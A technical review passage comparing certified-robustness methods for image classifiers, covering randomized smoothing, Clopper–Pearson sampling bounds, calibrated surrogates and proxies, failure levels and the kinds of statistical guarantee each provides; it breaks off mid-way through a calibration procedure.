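# Comparing certified-robustness methods fairly: sampling budgets, failure levels and calibration data

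## Background: how sampled and learned certificates are made

Researchers in certified robustness, a part of machine learning, try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. These proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. A robustness certificate guarantees, for one particular input, that no change smaller than a given distance, called the certified radius, can change the classifier's answer. For images, researchers often use the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1 allows one pixel to change by its full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels to change by about 8 steps each.

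Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates for large networks. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input and counts the votes. This is slow, so several groups have tried to replace most of the voting with a network or threshold that they prepare once and reuse. It is hard to judge whether the replacement is as good as the original, because the two kinds of certificate differ in how they are made and what they guarantee.

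### Why an attack test cannot replace a certificate

One way to test whether a classifier is robust is to attack it. AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning by the user, is the current standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and the benchmark RobustBench relies on it. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, but if every attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, *Robust and Accurate*, 2022).

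The upper bound can be much too high, because it depends on the attacker's skill and care. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a decade in which researchers broke each other's defences. Of nine defences that one leading conference accepted in 2018, seven fell to attacks adapted to them. A later team broke all thirteen of the newer defences it examined. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, AutoAttack succeeded against the defence 52% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. Mistakes in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found such mistakes in adaptive attacks on the same defence, and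 judged it significantly more robust than its critics had reported, though still vulnerable.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a standard certificate as sound but not complete. When the certificate covers an input, the prediction is stable within the radius, but predictions may also be stable for inputs it does not cover.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

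Smoothing builds a second classifier, the smoothed classifier, from an ordinary one, the base classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to every pixel of an input x. The base classifier's output varies with the noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often. The probability that the base classifier returns that class, over all possible draws of the noise, is the top-class probability, p_A.

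Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that p_A is all one needs to know for a certificate. If p_A is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant at every distance below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

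If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who changes a hundred pixels by 16 brightness steps each moves the image by slightly less than R, so the attacker cannot change the prediction.

The proof bounds how much an attacker can gain by moving the input. A move of length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and some of the copies may cross into another class. How many cross depends on the base classifier, and the theorem assumes nothing about it. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst case, the base classifier with the given p_A at x that loses the most votes when the cloud shifts. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its top-class probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the majority is lost. Every other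 base classifier with the same p_A keeps at least this probability. The formula is therefore tight, since no one who knows only that p_A = 0.9, and not how the remaining votes divide, can certify a larger radius.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, however large, which is why smoothing worked on full-size photographs when other certification methods could not. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and it is worth little unless the base classifier handles noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. A higher σ allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, because the noise obscures more of the image.

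### Estimating p_A by sampling

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call CERTIFY, which works on one input at a time:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, n₀, and note the class with the most votes. This is the candidate class.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of n noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and count the votes for the candidate.
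3. From that count, compute a lower confidence limit for the candidate's probability. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact limit for a probability that one estimates from a fixed number of yes/no trials. The true probability lies below the limit with probability at most α, the failure level.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

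Step 2 uses fresh samples because the class that wins the small vote in step 1 may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the estimate of its probability upward. With fresh samples, a bad guess in step 1 does little harm, because the wrong candidate will usually collect fewer than half of the votes in the larger sample and the procedure will abstain.

The standard settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the candidate wins 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then about 0.897 and the radius about 0.632, slightly less than the 0.641 that a known p_A of 0.9 would give. The gap widens with fewer samples. For this fixed input, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most 0.001 over the random draws of noise.

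In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran the network 100,100 times to certify each image. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, this took about 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and about 110 seconds per image for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They certified only 500 ImageNet images. Hardware has since improved, but the procedure has changed less. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still gives 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input as typical.

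### Two ways of counting certified inputs

Researchers summarise a set of certificates in one of two ways. The first is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that a method classifies correctly and certifies to at least radius r. An abstention counts as a failure, and so does a wrong label, whatever its radius. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. They call this figure "approximate" certified accuracy because each certificate has its own small chance of being wrong.

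The certified ratio at radius r is the share of inputs that a method certifies to radius r, whether or not the predicted label is correct. Because a wrong prediction can also be stable, the ratio is never lower than the certified accuracy and is often well above it. For ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08% for the same network. Comparing one method's ratio with another's accuracy can therefore introduce a difference of about 14 points that has nothing to do with robustness.

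### Certificates without thousands of runs per input

CERTIFY estimates p_A from scratch for every input. A surrogate is a network trained to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the clean image in one run. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, collected the votes of 100,000 noisy copies of each training image and trained a surrogate to reproduce the vote shares. For a new image, they treated the predicted shares as real counts in the usual confidence bound. That bound accounts for sampling error but not for the surrogate's prediction error, and the paper names the missing mathematical support as its main limitation. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, add a correction. They take a calibration set of held-out inputs, sample noisy copies of each, and record how far the surrogate's top-class probability exceeds a sampled lower bound for the same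 class. They then choose a calibration offset δ large enough to cover this gap on all but a chosen share of inputs. A new input gets the radius σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ), where q_A is the surrogate's prediction. With σ = 0.5, a prediction of 0.93 and an offset of 0.03, the radius is again 0.64, and computing it takes a single run. If q_A − δ is not above 1/2, the input gets no certificate.

Lin and colleagues avoid the repeated runs with an approximation rather than a trained predictor. They treat the network as linear near the input, work out roughly how noise would spread its output scores, and draw their samples from a simple distribution over class probabilities that fits this spread. Drawing these samples takes almost no compute, but the confidence bound covers only the error from drawing them. How well the samples match the network's real votes depends on the approximation, for which Lin and colleagues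 give a theoretical justification.

A calibrated proxy needs no estimate of p_A at test time. In ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the proxy adds one draw of noise to the input, runs the classifier once, and approves the prediction if the predicted class scores above a threshold. A high score does not by itself prove robustness, so the guarantee depends on how the threshold is chosen. Zargarbashi and colleagues fix a radius and run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration inputs. Only the inputs it fails to certify can lead to a false approval, in which the proxy accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. They then pick the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves these inputs rarely enough, with a margin to account for how far the attacker can move the input. The proxy gives a yes or no at the chosen radius, whereas CERTIFY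 and the surrogates give each input its own radius. The label still comes from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, which brings the total to 51 runs. A user can also run the full certificate only when the proxy refuses.

A certificate can also come from building a network whose output can never change faster than a known rate K as the input moves (K is its Lipschitz constant). For a two-class network with output f(x), whose sign decides the class, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K, because the output cannot reach zero over any shorter distance. Computing it takes one run of the network and no sampling, so there is no chance of sampling failure. Multiplying the rates of all the layers gives a valid K for any ordinary feed-forward network, but this K is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by using layers that preserve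 distances, and scales the design to networks of one to two billion parameters. This approach needs a network designed and trained for it, whereas smoothing works with almost any existing classifier that tolerates noise.

### The problem of comparison

The methods differ in several ways at once, as their main published settings show.

| Method | Runs per input at test time | One-off work for certification | Failure level | What the failure level covers |
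|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (CERTIFY) | 100,100 | none | 0.001 | each fixed input, over the draws of noise |
| Calibrated surrogate (RRISE) | 1 | 10,000 noisy runs per training input, surrogate training, calibration | 0.25 | an average over inputs and calibration sets |
| Calibrated proxy (ProxC) | 51, of which 50 for the label | about 2,000 noisy runs on each of 200 to 500 calibration inputs | 0.05 | an average over inputs and calibration sets |
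| Bounded sensitivity (LipNeXt) | 1 | none beyond training a special network | none | no sampling failure |

A table of certified accuracies can favour any of these methods, depending on what its compiler holds fixed. If only test-time runs count, sampling compares very poorly. But for someone with a thousand images to certify, the surrogate's one-off work may exceed the work of sampling. A limit on the average failure rate over inputs doesn't help a user who needs a limit of 0.001 at every input, and a user who accepts no sampling failure can use only the bounded network. Giving two methods the same failure level doesn't make the comparison fair either. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues loosen the sampling methods' level to 0.25 to match the surrogate's. For sampling, this limits the chance of an unlucky draw at each input, but for the surrogate it limits only an average, so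 some kinds of input may fail far more often.

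## Theory: what a number of samples buys at a given failure level

For a given σ, the radius from CERTIFY depends only on the lower limit for p_A. Elementary statistics determines how close a given number of samples can bring this limit to the true p_A while keeping the probability that the limit exceeds p_A at most α. This guarantee is called pointwise because α applies to each fixed input.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

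Suppose the base classifier returns the candidate class with probability p on each noisy copy. The copies are independent, so the number of votes X for the candidate follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. The user observes a count k but does not know p. For any value of p, the user can compute the chance of getting k votes or more. This chance rises with p, so a small chance means that p is too low to explain the count. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound L is the value at which the chance reaches α:

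P(Binomial(n, L) ≥ k) = α.

If k = 0, L is 0.

The bound L exceeds the true p with probability at most α, whatever p is. Higher counts give higher bounds, so for a fixed p, L exceeds p only when the count X reaches some critical value k*. If p equaled the bound computed from k*, the chance of k* or more votes would be exactly α. The true p is smaller than that bound, so the chance is less than α.

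Software computes L as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) states the bound in this form and applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for recognising known images).

Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. It is still conservative, meaning that its failure probability is usually below α, because votes come in whole numbers. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with two samples and α = 0.05, where the bounds for zero, one and two votes are 0, 0.025 and 0.224. If the true p is 0.1, the bound is too high only when there are two votes, which happens with probability 0.01, a fifth of α. If p is above 0.224, the bound cannot fail.

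### The ceiling on the radius

When all n votes agree, the chance of such a count is pⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives L = α^(1/n). No other count gives a higher bound, so CERTIFY cannot certify a radius above

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Cohen and colleagues point out that this limit applies even to a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. The limit is also why their graphs of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop suddenly to zero.

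The same limit applies to any fixed rule that turns votes into a lower bound on p. If the rule returns b when all n votes agree, and the true p is just below b, then a unanimous vote occurs with probability pⁿ and makes the rule fail, because b exceeds p. To keep the failure probability within α for every such p, b can be at most α^(1/n).

| Votes n | Ceiling at α = 0.001 | Ceiling at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
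| 100 | 1.50σ | 2.20σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.99σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.64σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 4.19σ |

Each tenfold increase in votes buys less than the one before. At α = 0.001 the first adds 0.96σ and the third only 0.61σ.

Turning the formula round gives the number of votes needed to reach a ceiling of zσ:

n = ln(1/α) / ln(1/Φ(z)).

The number of votes needed depends on the failure level α only through ln(1/α), which is 6.91 for α = 0.001 and 1.39 for α = 0.25. The stricter level therefore needs about five times as many votes for the same ceiling. A ceiling of 3σ needs 5,114 votes at α = 0.001 and 1,027 at α = 0.25. For 4σ at α = 0.001, the formula gives about 218,000 votes, so the figure of roughly 100,000 in Cohen and colleagues is right only as an order of magnitude.

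Near the ceiling, loosening the sampling method's α to 0.25 to match a surrogate in a comparison has the same effect as taking five times as many samples.

A calibrated surrogate also has a maximum radius. Its predicted probability cannot exceed 1, so after subtracting the offset δ its radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is 1.88σ for δ = 0.03. Sampling can reach the same radius with 227 votes at α = 0.001, or with 46 at α = 0.25. At large radii, sampling with a small budget may therefore certify inputs that the surrogate cannot, however accurate its predictions are.

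### Inputs whose votes are divided

Many inputs are far below the ceiling. An input with p_A = 0.8, for example, would have a radius of 0.842σ if p_A were known. If exactly 80% of the votes go to the candidate, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are as follows.

| Votes for the candidate | α | Bound on p_A | Radius | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.758 | 0.701σ | 0.140σ |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.791 | 0.809σ | 0.033σ |
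| 80,000 of 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.796 | 0.828σ | 0.014σ |
| 80,000 of 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.799 | 0.839σ | 0.003σ |

The lower confidence bound on a vote share lies roughly z√(p(1 − p)/n) below the observed share p, where n is the number of votes and z is 3.09 for a failure level of α = 0.001 and 0.67 for α = 0.25. A hundred times as many votes therefore makes this gap about ten times smaller.

For these inputs, a stricter α requires a larger increase in votes than it does at the ceiling. The two values of z differ by a factor of 4.6, and the gap shrinks only with the square root of n, so the number of votes must grow by a factor of about 4.6², or 21. The factor is slightly lower at small budgets. Matching the bound that 1,000 votes give at α = 0.25 takes about 18,500 votes at α = 0.001. The factor therefore varies across a test set, and is about five for inputs at the ceiling and about twenty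 for inputs with p_A near 0.8.

However, the difference in radius is often small. The two failure levels give radii that differ by only 0.011σ with 100,000 votes, but by 0.108σ with 1,000 votes, which can change whether an input is certified at a given test radius.

The failure level α also determines how large a majority an input needs to get any certificate. The bound exceeds 1/2 with 66 of 100 votes if α = 0.001, but with only 54 if α = 0.25.

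All these numbers are for a user who fixed the candidate class and n before looking at the votes and computed a single bound. Otherwise, the true failure probability can be larger than the α in the paper.

### Choosing the class and bounding it with the same votes

CERTIFY uses 100 extra runs to choose the candidate class. One could instead skip these runs, take the winner of the main sample and apply the usual bound to its count. Park and colleagues describe standard smoothing this way in their background section, using a single set of n samples for both the class and the count.

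The worst case is an input on which two classes each have probability 1/2. Neither has a majority, so any certificate is false. Let k* be the smallest count for which the bound passes 1/2. If separate samples had chosen the candidate class, its count would reach k* with probability at most α. If the main sample chooses the winner, a false certificate appears when either class reaches k*. They cannot both reach it, because k* is more than half of the votes, so the two probabilities add and the limit on the probability of a false certificate becomes 2α.

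With 100 votes and α = 0.001, the probability of a false certificate rises from 0.0009 to 0.0018. With α = 0.25, it rises from 0.24 to 0.48, so an input with no majority class gets a certificate almost half the time.

Having more classes does not make the effect of reuse worse. A false certificate requires some class to collect well over half of the votes by luck, and at most two classes can have a probability near 1/2. Reuse has almost no effect on inputs with a clear winner, because the runner-up has practically no chance of coming first. For example, it is harmless for an input with p_A = 0.9 and thousands of votes.

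Separate samples remove the problem, and *Double Down on Defense* still uses them. The alternative is to keep the single sample and halve the failure level. Cohen and colleagues do something similar in PREDICT, a procedure that takes less computation and returns a class without a radius. PREDICT picks the two leading classes and applies a two-sided test to their counts, because either class could have come first by luck. In the example with two classes, 100 votes and α = 0.001, the two-sided test requires 67 votes and the one-sided bound requires 66.

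### Stopping when the result looks good

A budget of 100,000 samples is far more than most decisions need. Voráček considers the task of deciding whether a class's probability is above or below 0.4 when its true value is 0.5. After only 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong answer is about two in a billion. A user who sees the results as they arrive will want to stop early.

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not hold if the user keeps sampling until the bound passes 1/2. It covers one look at the count, at a value of n that does not depend on the votes. Suppose that a user looks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 votes, computes the bound at α = 0.001 each time, and stops as soon as it passes 1/2. If the candidate's true probability is 1/2, each look has a chance of nearly 0.001 of producing a false certificate. Two looks rarely both produce one, so the total chance is close to 0.004. If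 the user looks after every vote and keeps sampling indefinitely, a false certificate is certain to appear eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the random error of a running average, measured in its own standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed number.

A user can safely abandon an input early if it looks unlikely to be certified, because abstaining cannot produce a false certificate. A user can also safely choose n from a pilot sample, provided they discard the pilot votes and apply the bound to n fresh ones.

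Voráček proposes confidence sequences for users who want to stop early and still certify. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals simultaneously contain the true p, so the user can stop at any time and for any reason. Voráček builds these sequences in two ways.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to compute ordinary intervals at selected times and divide α among them. The shares cannot all be equal because there is no limit on the number of intervals. Voráček updates the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and gives the update at 2ᵏ votes the share α/(k(k + 1)), so that the shares add up to α. Between updates the last interval remains valid, and it always uses at least half of the votes collected so far. After n votes, the width of the interval contains a factor of log log n, which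 grows so slowly that it hardly matters, and no confidence sequence can have a better rate. In the experiments Voráček updates more often, each time the sample has grown by 10%, and adjusts the shares of α accordingly.

The other construction uses betting. A player starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets on whether the next vote will go to the candidate, at odds that would be fair if the candidate's probability were p. If p is the true value, no strategy can make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the player's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The player can therefore reject p if the wealth reaches 1/α. The confidence sequence consists of all values of p not yet rejected.

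Voráček's player estimates the candidate's probability from the votes so far as q = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1), where H is the number of votes for the candidate among the first t. The player then stakes a share q of the wealth on the candidate and the rest against it. If the next vote is for the candidate, the wealth is multiplied by q/p; otherwise it is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The bets do not depend on p, so one run works for every p, and a binary search finds the ends of the interval.

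Being free to stop early requires more votes when the votes are unanimous. At α = 0.001, a user who fixed n in advance can rule out p = 1/2 after 10 unanimous votes, since (1/2)¹⁰ is just below 0.001. The betting sequence needs 13, and the powers-of-two sequence needs 16. However, both let a user stop after a few dozen votes on an easy input, and in Voráček's trials both needed fewer samples on average than an earlier procedure with a few fixed stages.

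Both constructions are conservative, since the first adds up failure probabilities as if they never overlapped and the second uses an inequality. They are also designed for a narrower task than CERTIFY. Voráček's user wants to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, and stops sampling once the answer is clear. The result gives little information about how much larger the radius might be, so comparing the average radius from such a run with the average from 100,000 votes would be unfair.

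A certificate that uses an adaptive stopping rule can still be valid, but its final bound must account for the rule. Park and colleagues write that their early-stopping baseline stops adaptively and then reports a Clopper–Pearson radius. Readers of such a description should check whether the bound accounts for the stopping rule.

### Computing several bounds

Some certificates depend on two or more bounds all being correct. If each of m bounds fails with probability α, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as mα. The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which computes each bound at level α/m. This keeps the overall failure probability at or below α, even if the bounds come from the same votes, because the probability that at least one event occurs never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities.

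Horváth and colleagues, for example, use a smoothed selector to send each input either to a robust network or to a more accurate one without guarantees. A certificate requires both the selector's decision and the robust network's prediction to be stable, so they run two tests, each at level α/2, and return the smaller radius. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which deals with predictors that are themselves random, needs 3M bounds to hold simultaneously and gives each 1/(3M) of the total failure level.

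The same correction can make early stopping valid when the number of looks is fixed. For example, Voráček describes a procedure from another 2022 paper by Horváth and colleagues that tries to certify an input with 100 votes, then 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000. Each attempt gets a quarter of α. This even split gives the small samples less power than they could have, and the procedure must abstain if it cannot certify the input with 120,000 votes.

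Splitting α requires relatively few extra votes because the number needed for a given ceiling depends on the logarithm of α. At α = 0.001, dividing it among a thousand bounds only doubles the votes needed, since ln(1,000,000) is twice ln(1,000). Tasks with many outputs, such as labelling every pixel of an image, can also use the Holm correction. It tests the clearest of m cases at α/m, the next at α/(m − 1) and so on, and is never weaker than an even split. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) report in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that an earlier method for image segmentation uses this correction.

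### Bounding the top two classes together

CERTIFY computes only one bound because it assumes the worst about the other classes, namely that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival. A more general form of the theorem in Cohen and colleagues uses the runner-up's probability p_B as well:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_B = 1 − p_A, this is the usual radius. If several rivals share the remaining probability, the radius is larger, and it can be positive even when p_A is below 1/2. For example, CERTIFY abstains if 10,000 votes give the leading class 4,500 and no rival more than 1,500. But with α = 0.001 split equally between the two bounds, the lower bound for the leader is 0.434, the upper bound for the strongest rival is 0.162, and the certified radius is 0.41σ. Voráček found that using both bounds raised the average certified radius of a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1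 from 0.50 to 0.61.

Researchers disagree on whether splitting α into two halves is enough. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, call this split an error. They argue that the user must bound all c classes at level α/c because nobody knows in advance which class is the runner-up, and they support this with a computed counterexample.

But if separate samples chose the candidate, splitting α into two halves is enough. The true runner-up among the other classes is unknown, but it does not depend on the votes. The highest count among the rivals is at least as large as the true runner-up's count, so it gives an upper bound at least as high. The bound from the true runner-up's count falls below p_B with probability at most α/2, so the same limit holds for the bound from the highest count. Voráček makes essentially this argument. The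 objection applies when the same votes also choose the leading class, because that choice inflates the leader's count.

Delattre and colleagues' method is valid in any case, and it avoids most of the looseness that comes from bounding a thousand classes separately. It uses the small first sample to sort the classes into groups, starting with the leader, the runner-up and everything else. If the last group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves that group's largest class into a group of its own, and repeats this until the last group no longer has more votes than the runner-up. It then draws the main sample and divides α among the groups, usually three to five. No class can be more probable than the group that contains it, so the highest upper bound among the rival groups also covers the true runner-up. In their tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the method came close to the better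 of CERTIFY and the version with all c bounds. They describe their intervals as having exact coverage, but they define this as coverage of at least 1 − α, so the method is conservative.

In *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, Liang (2025) tries to avoid splitting α. Two separate bounds allow for both estimates being at their worst at once, which is unlikely. Liang bounds the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) directly, by searching for the class probabilities with a small margin that best explain the observed lead. The idea is sound, and the reported gains at moderate margins are small and plausible. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a margin of 2 rises from 66.2% to 67.0%.

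The results at large margins are not plausible. Liang reports a certified accuracy of 53.8% at every tested margin from 3.0 to 4.5, where separate bounds certify nothing. Even unanimous votes cannot certify a margin above 2Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which is 3.0 for 100 votes at α = 0.001. We can bound this ceiling without knowing Liang's settings. On a ten-class dataset, separate bounds use an α at most ten times smaller, and they fail at 3.0, so with 100 votes or more the ceiling must be below 3.4. Any certificates at 3.5 and above therefore violate the stated failure level.

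Liang also applies betting to classifiers that return scores between 0 and 1 instead of single votes. Betting can handle these scores because the player stakes money on how far each one lies from a proposed average, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound does not cover them. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) sets out this general form. The intervals are narrow when the scores vary little, which helps with samples of only 100 to 500.

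For each noisy copy, Liang takes the difference between the top class's score and the best rival's, and bounds the average difference from below. This is conservative, because the best rival may change from copy to copy, and its average score is then higher than that of any single rival. A second version applies Φ⁻¹ to every score before averaging, which is not safe. With two classes and scores above 1/2, the average of Φ⁻¹ is at least as large as Φ⁻¹ of the average. The radius formula uses Φ⁻¹ of the average, and a lower bound on the average of Φ⁻¹ may exceed it. Averaging scores also creates a different smoothed classifier from counting votes, so a difference in radius between the two need not come from the statistics.

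### Using up the whole failure level

The remaining inefficiency is in the Clopper–Pearson bound itself, which usually fails less often than α allows. Voráček removes the slack with a randomised version. After counting k votes, the user draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves

P(Binomial(n, L) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, L) = k) = α.

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and smaller values of W give higher bounds, so the randomised bound is never worse. It exceeds p with probability exactly α, whatever p is, and Voráček proves that no other interval at the same level is more likely to exclude values that are too low.

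When all the votes agree, the randomised bound is (α/W)^(1/n). This can exceed the earlier ceiling, which applied only to rules that always give the same answer for the same votes. If W is at most α, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. An infinite radius is false for nearly any real classifier, but it occurs rarely enough to stay within the permitted failure level.

With randomisation, two users with identical votes can report different radii, and a user who redraws W until the radius looks good loses the guarantee. The user must draw W once for each input and keep it.

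The table compares the procedures' ceilings at the same number of votes, n = 16,384, with α = 0.001. We use a power of two for n so that the update schedule is not at a disadvantage.

| Procedure | Ceiling | Failure probability of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| One Clopper–Pearson bound, class chosen separately | 3.34σ | at most α |
| Randomised Clopper–Pearson bound | 3.37σ for the median W | exactly α |
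| Top two classes, α/2 each | 3.31σ | at most α |
| Three to five groups of classes | 3.30σ to 3.28σ | at most α |
| A bound for each of 1,000 classes | 3.14σ | at most α |
| Confidence sequence, updates at powers of two | 3.18σ | at most α |
| Confidence sequence, betting | 3.17σ | at most α |

The repairs lower the ceiling on the certified radius by at most 0.2σ. Loosening α from 0.001 to 0.25 at 10,000 votes raises it by 0.44σ, about twice as much, so a researcher who wants a fair comparison has little reason to skip the repairs.

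## Theory: what each failure probability covers

The α of CERTIFY bounds the failure probability for each input separately, while the α of a surrogate or proxy bounds only an average. These are two of the six kinds of guarantee that matter in a comparison.

### Six guarantees

Let F(x) be the event that a method certifies an input x and the certificate is false, meaning that some point within the stated radius does not get the stated class. If the method abstains, F(x) does not occur.

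LipNeXt gives a deterministic guarantee, which rules out F(x) for every x. For example, if a two-class network with K = 1 outputs 0.8, the radius is 0.8 and does not depend on chance.

The pointwise guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues prove for CERTIFY, holds at each input separately:

P_noise(F(x)) ≤ α for every x.

At α = 0.001, a blurred picture of a rare animal has the same protection as a sharp picture of a dog.

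A marginal guarantee averages over a random input X, the calibration set and the noise:

P_X,calibration,noise(F(X)) ≤ α.

Suppose a camera takes 5% of its pictures at night, and a method issues a false certificate for every night picture but none for day pictures. This method satisfies the marginal guarantee at α = 0.05.

A simultaneous guarantee covers a whole test set of N inputs at once:

P(F(x₁) or F(x₂) or … or F(x_N)) ≤ α.

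With N = 500 and α = 0.001, there is a 99.9% chance that all the certificates for the 500 inputs are true.

A guarantee can also be conditional on the calibration set. Once a user has drawn a calibration set, the method has some fixed failure rate on future inputs. The guarantee limits this rate for most calibration sets:

P_calibration( P_X,noise(F(X) | calibration set) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − η.

If α and η are both 0.05 and many teams each collect their own calibration set, at least about 19 in 20 teams will get a method that fails on at most 5% of inputs.

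The last guarantee is conditional on certification:

P(F(X) | the method certifies X) ≤ α.

If a method certifies 400 of 1,000 inputs and 20 of those certificates are false, it has failed on 2% of all inputs but on 5% of the certified ones.

### Which guarantee implies which

| Guarantee | Also gives | Does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | all the others, with α = 0 | |
| Pointwise at α | marginal at α; simultaneous over N inputs at Nα | conditional on certification at α |
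| Simultaneous at α | pointwise at α for the N inputs | a limit for any other input |
| Conditional on the calibration set, at α and η | marginal at α + η | pointwise |
| Conditional on certification at α | marginal at α | pointwise |
| Marginal at α | conditional on certification at α divided by the certified share | pointwise at any level below 1 |

If the failure probability is at most α at every input, its average over inputs is also at most α, so a pointwise guarantee implies a marginal one. The converse is false, because the failure probability is 1 on the night pictures even though the average is 0.05.

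A sampling method can extend its guarantee from single inputs to a whole test set with a modest increase in samples. If CERTIFY runs on 500 images at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 39%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 0.001 by lowering α to 0.001/500 for each image, which takes 1.9 times as many samples for the same maximum certifiable radius.

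Even a pointwise guarantee does not limit the error rate among certified inputs. Suppose every input in a dataset has two classes with probability 1/2 each. CERTIFY abstains on nearly all of them, and the few certificates it issues are all false. The guarantee still holds because it limits how often CERTIFY issues a false certificate across all runs, including those where it abstains. At α = 0.001 this rarely matters. If CERTIFY certifies half of the inputs, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.2% of the expected number issued.

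The same reasoning applies to certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues describe a correction that would make their "approximate" figure hold with high probability over the noise, but they omit it because the difference is negligible when α is small. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, α = 0.001 allows ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. At the α of 0.25 that Park and colleagues use for the sampling methods in their comparison, the number allowed rises to 2,500.

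### How a surrogate gets its lower bound

Park and colleagues choose the calibration offset δ by conformal prediction, a method that uses a predictor's errors on held-out data to limit its errors on new data. They divide the total failure level into two parts. One part, β, covers the sampling noise in the calibration runs, and the other, γ, covers the surrogate's own prediction errors. The procedure is as follows:

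1. Take M calibration inputs from the distribution that future inputs will come from. They need no labels, but the surrogate must not have trained on them, because its errors on training inputs are usually smaller.
2. For each calibration input xᵢ, run the surrogate once. Note its top class and the probability q_A(xᵢ) that it predicts for that class.
3. Run the base classifier on n noisy copies of xᵢ, count the votes for the surrogate's class, and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound Lᵢ at failure level β.
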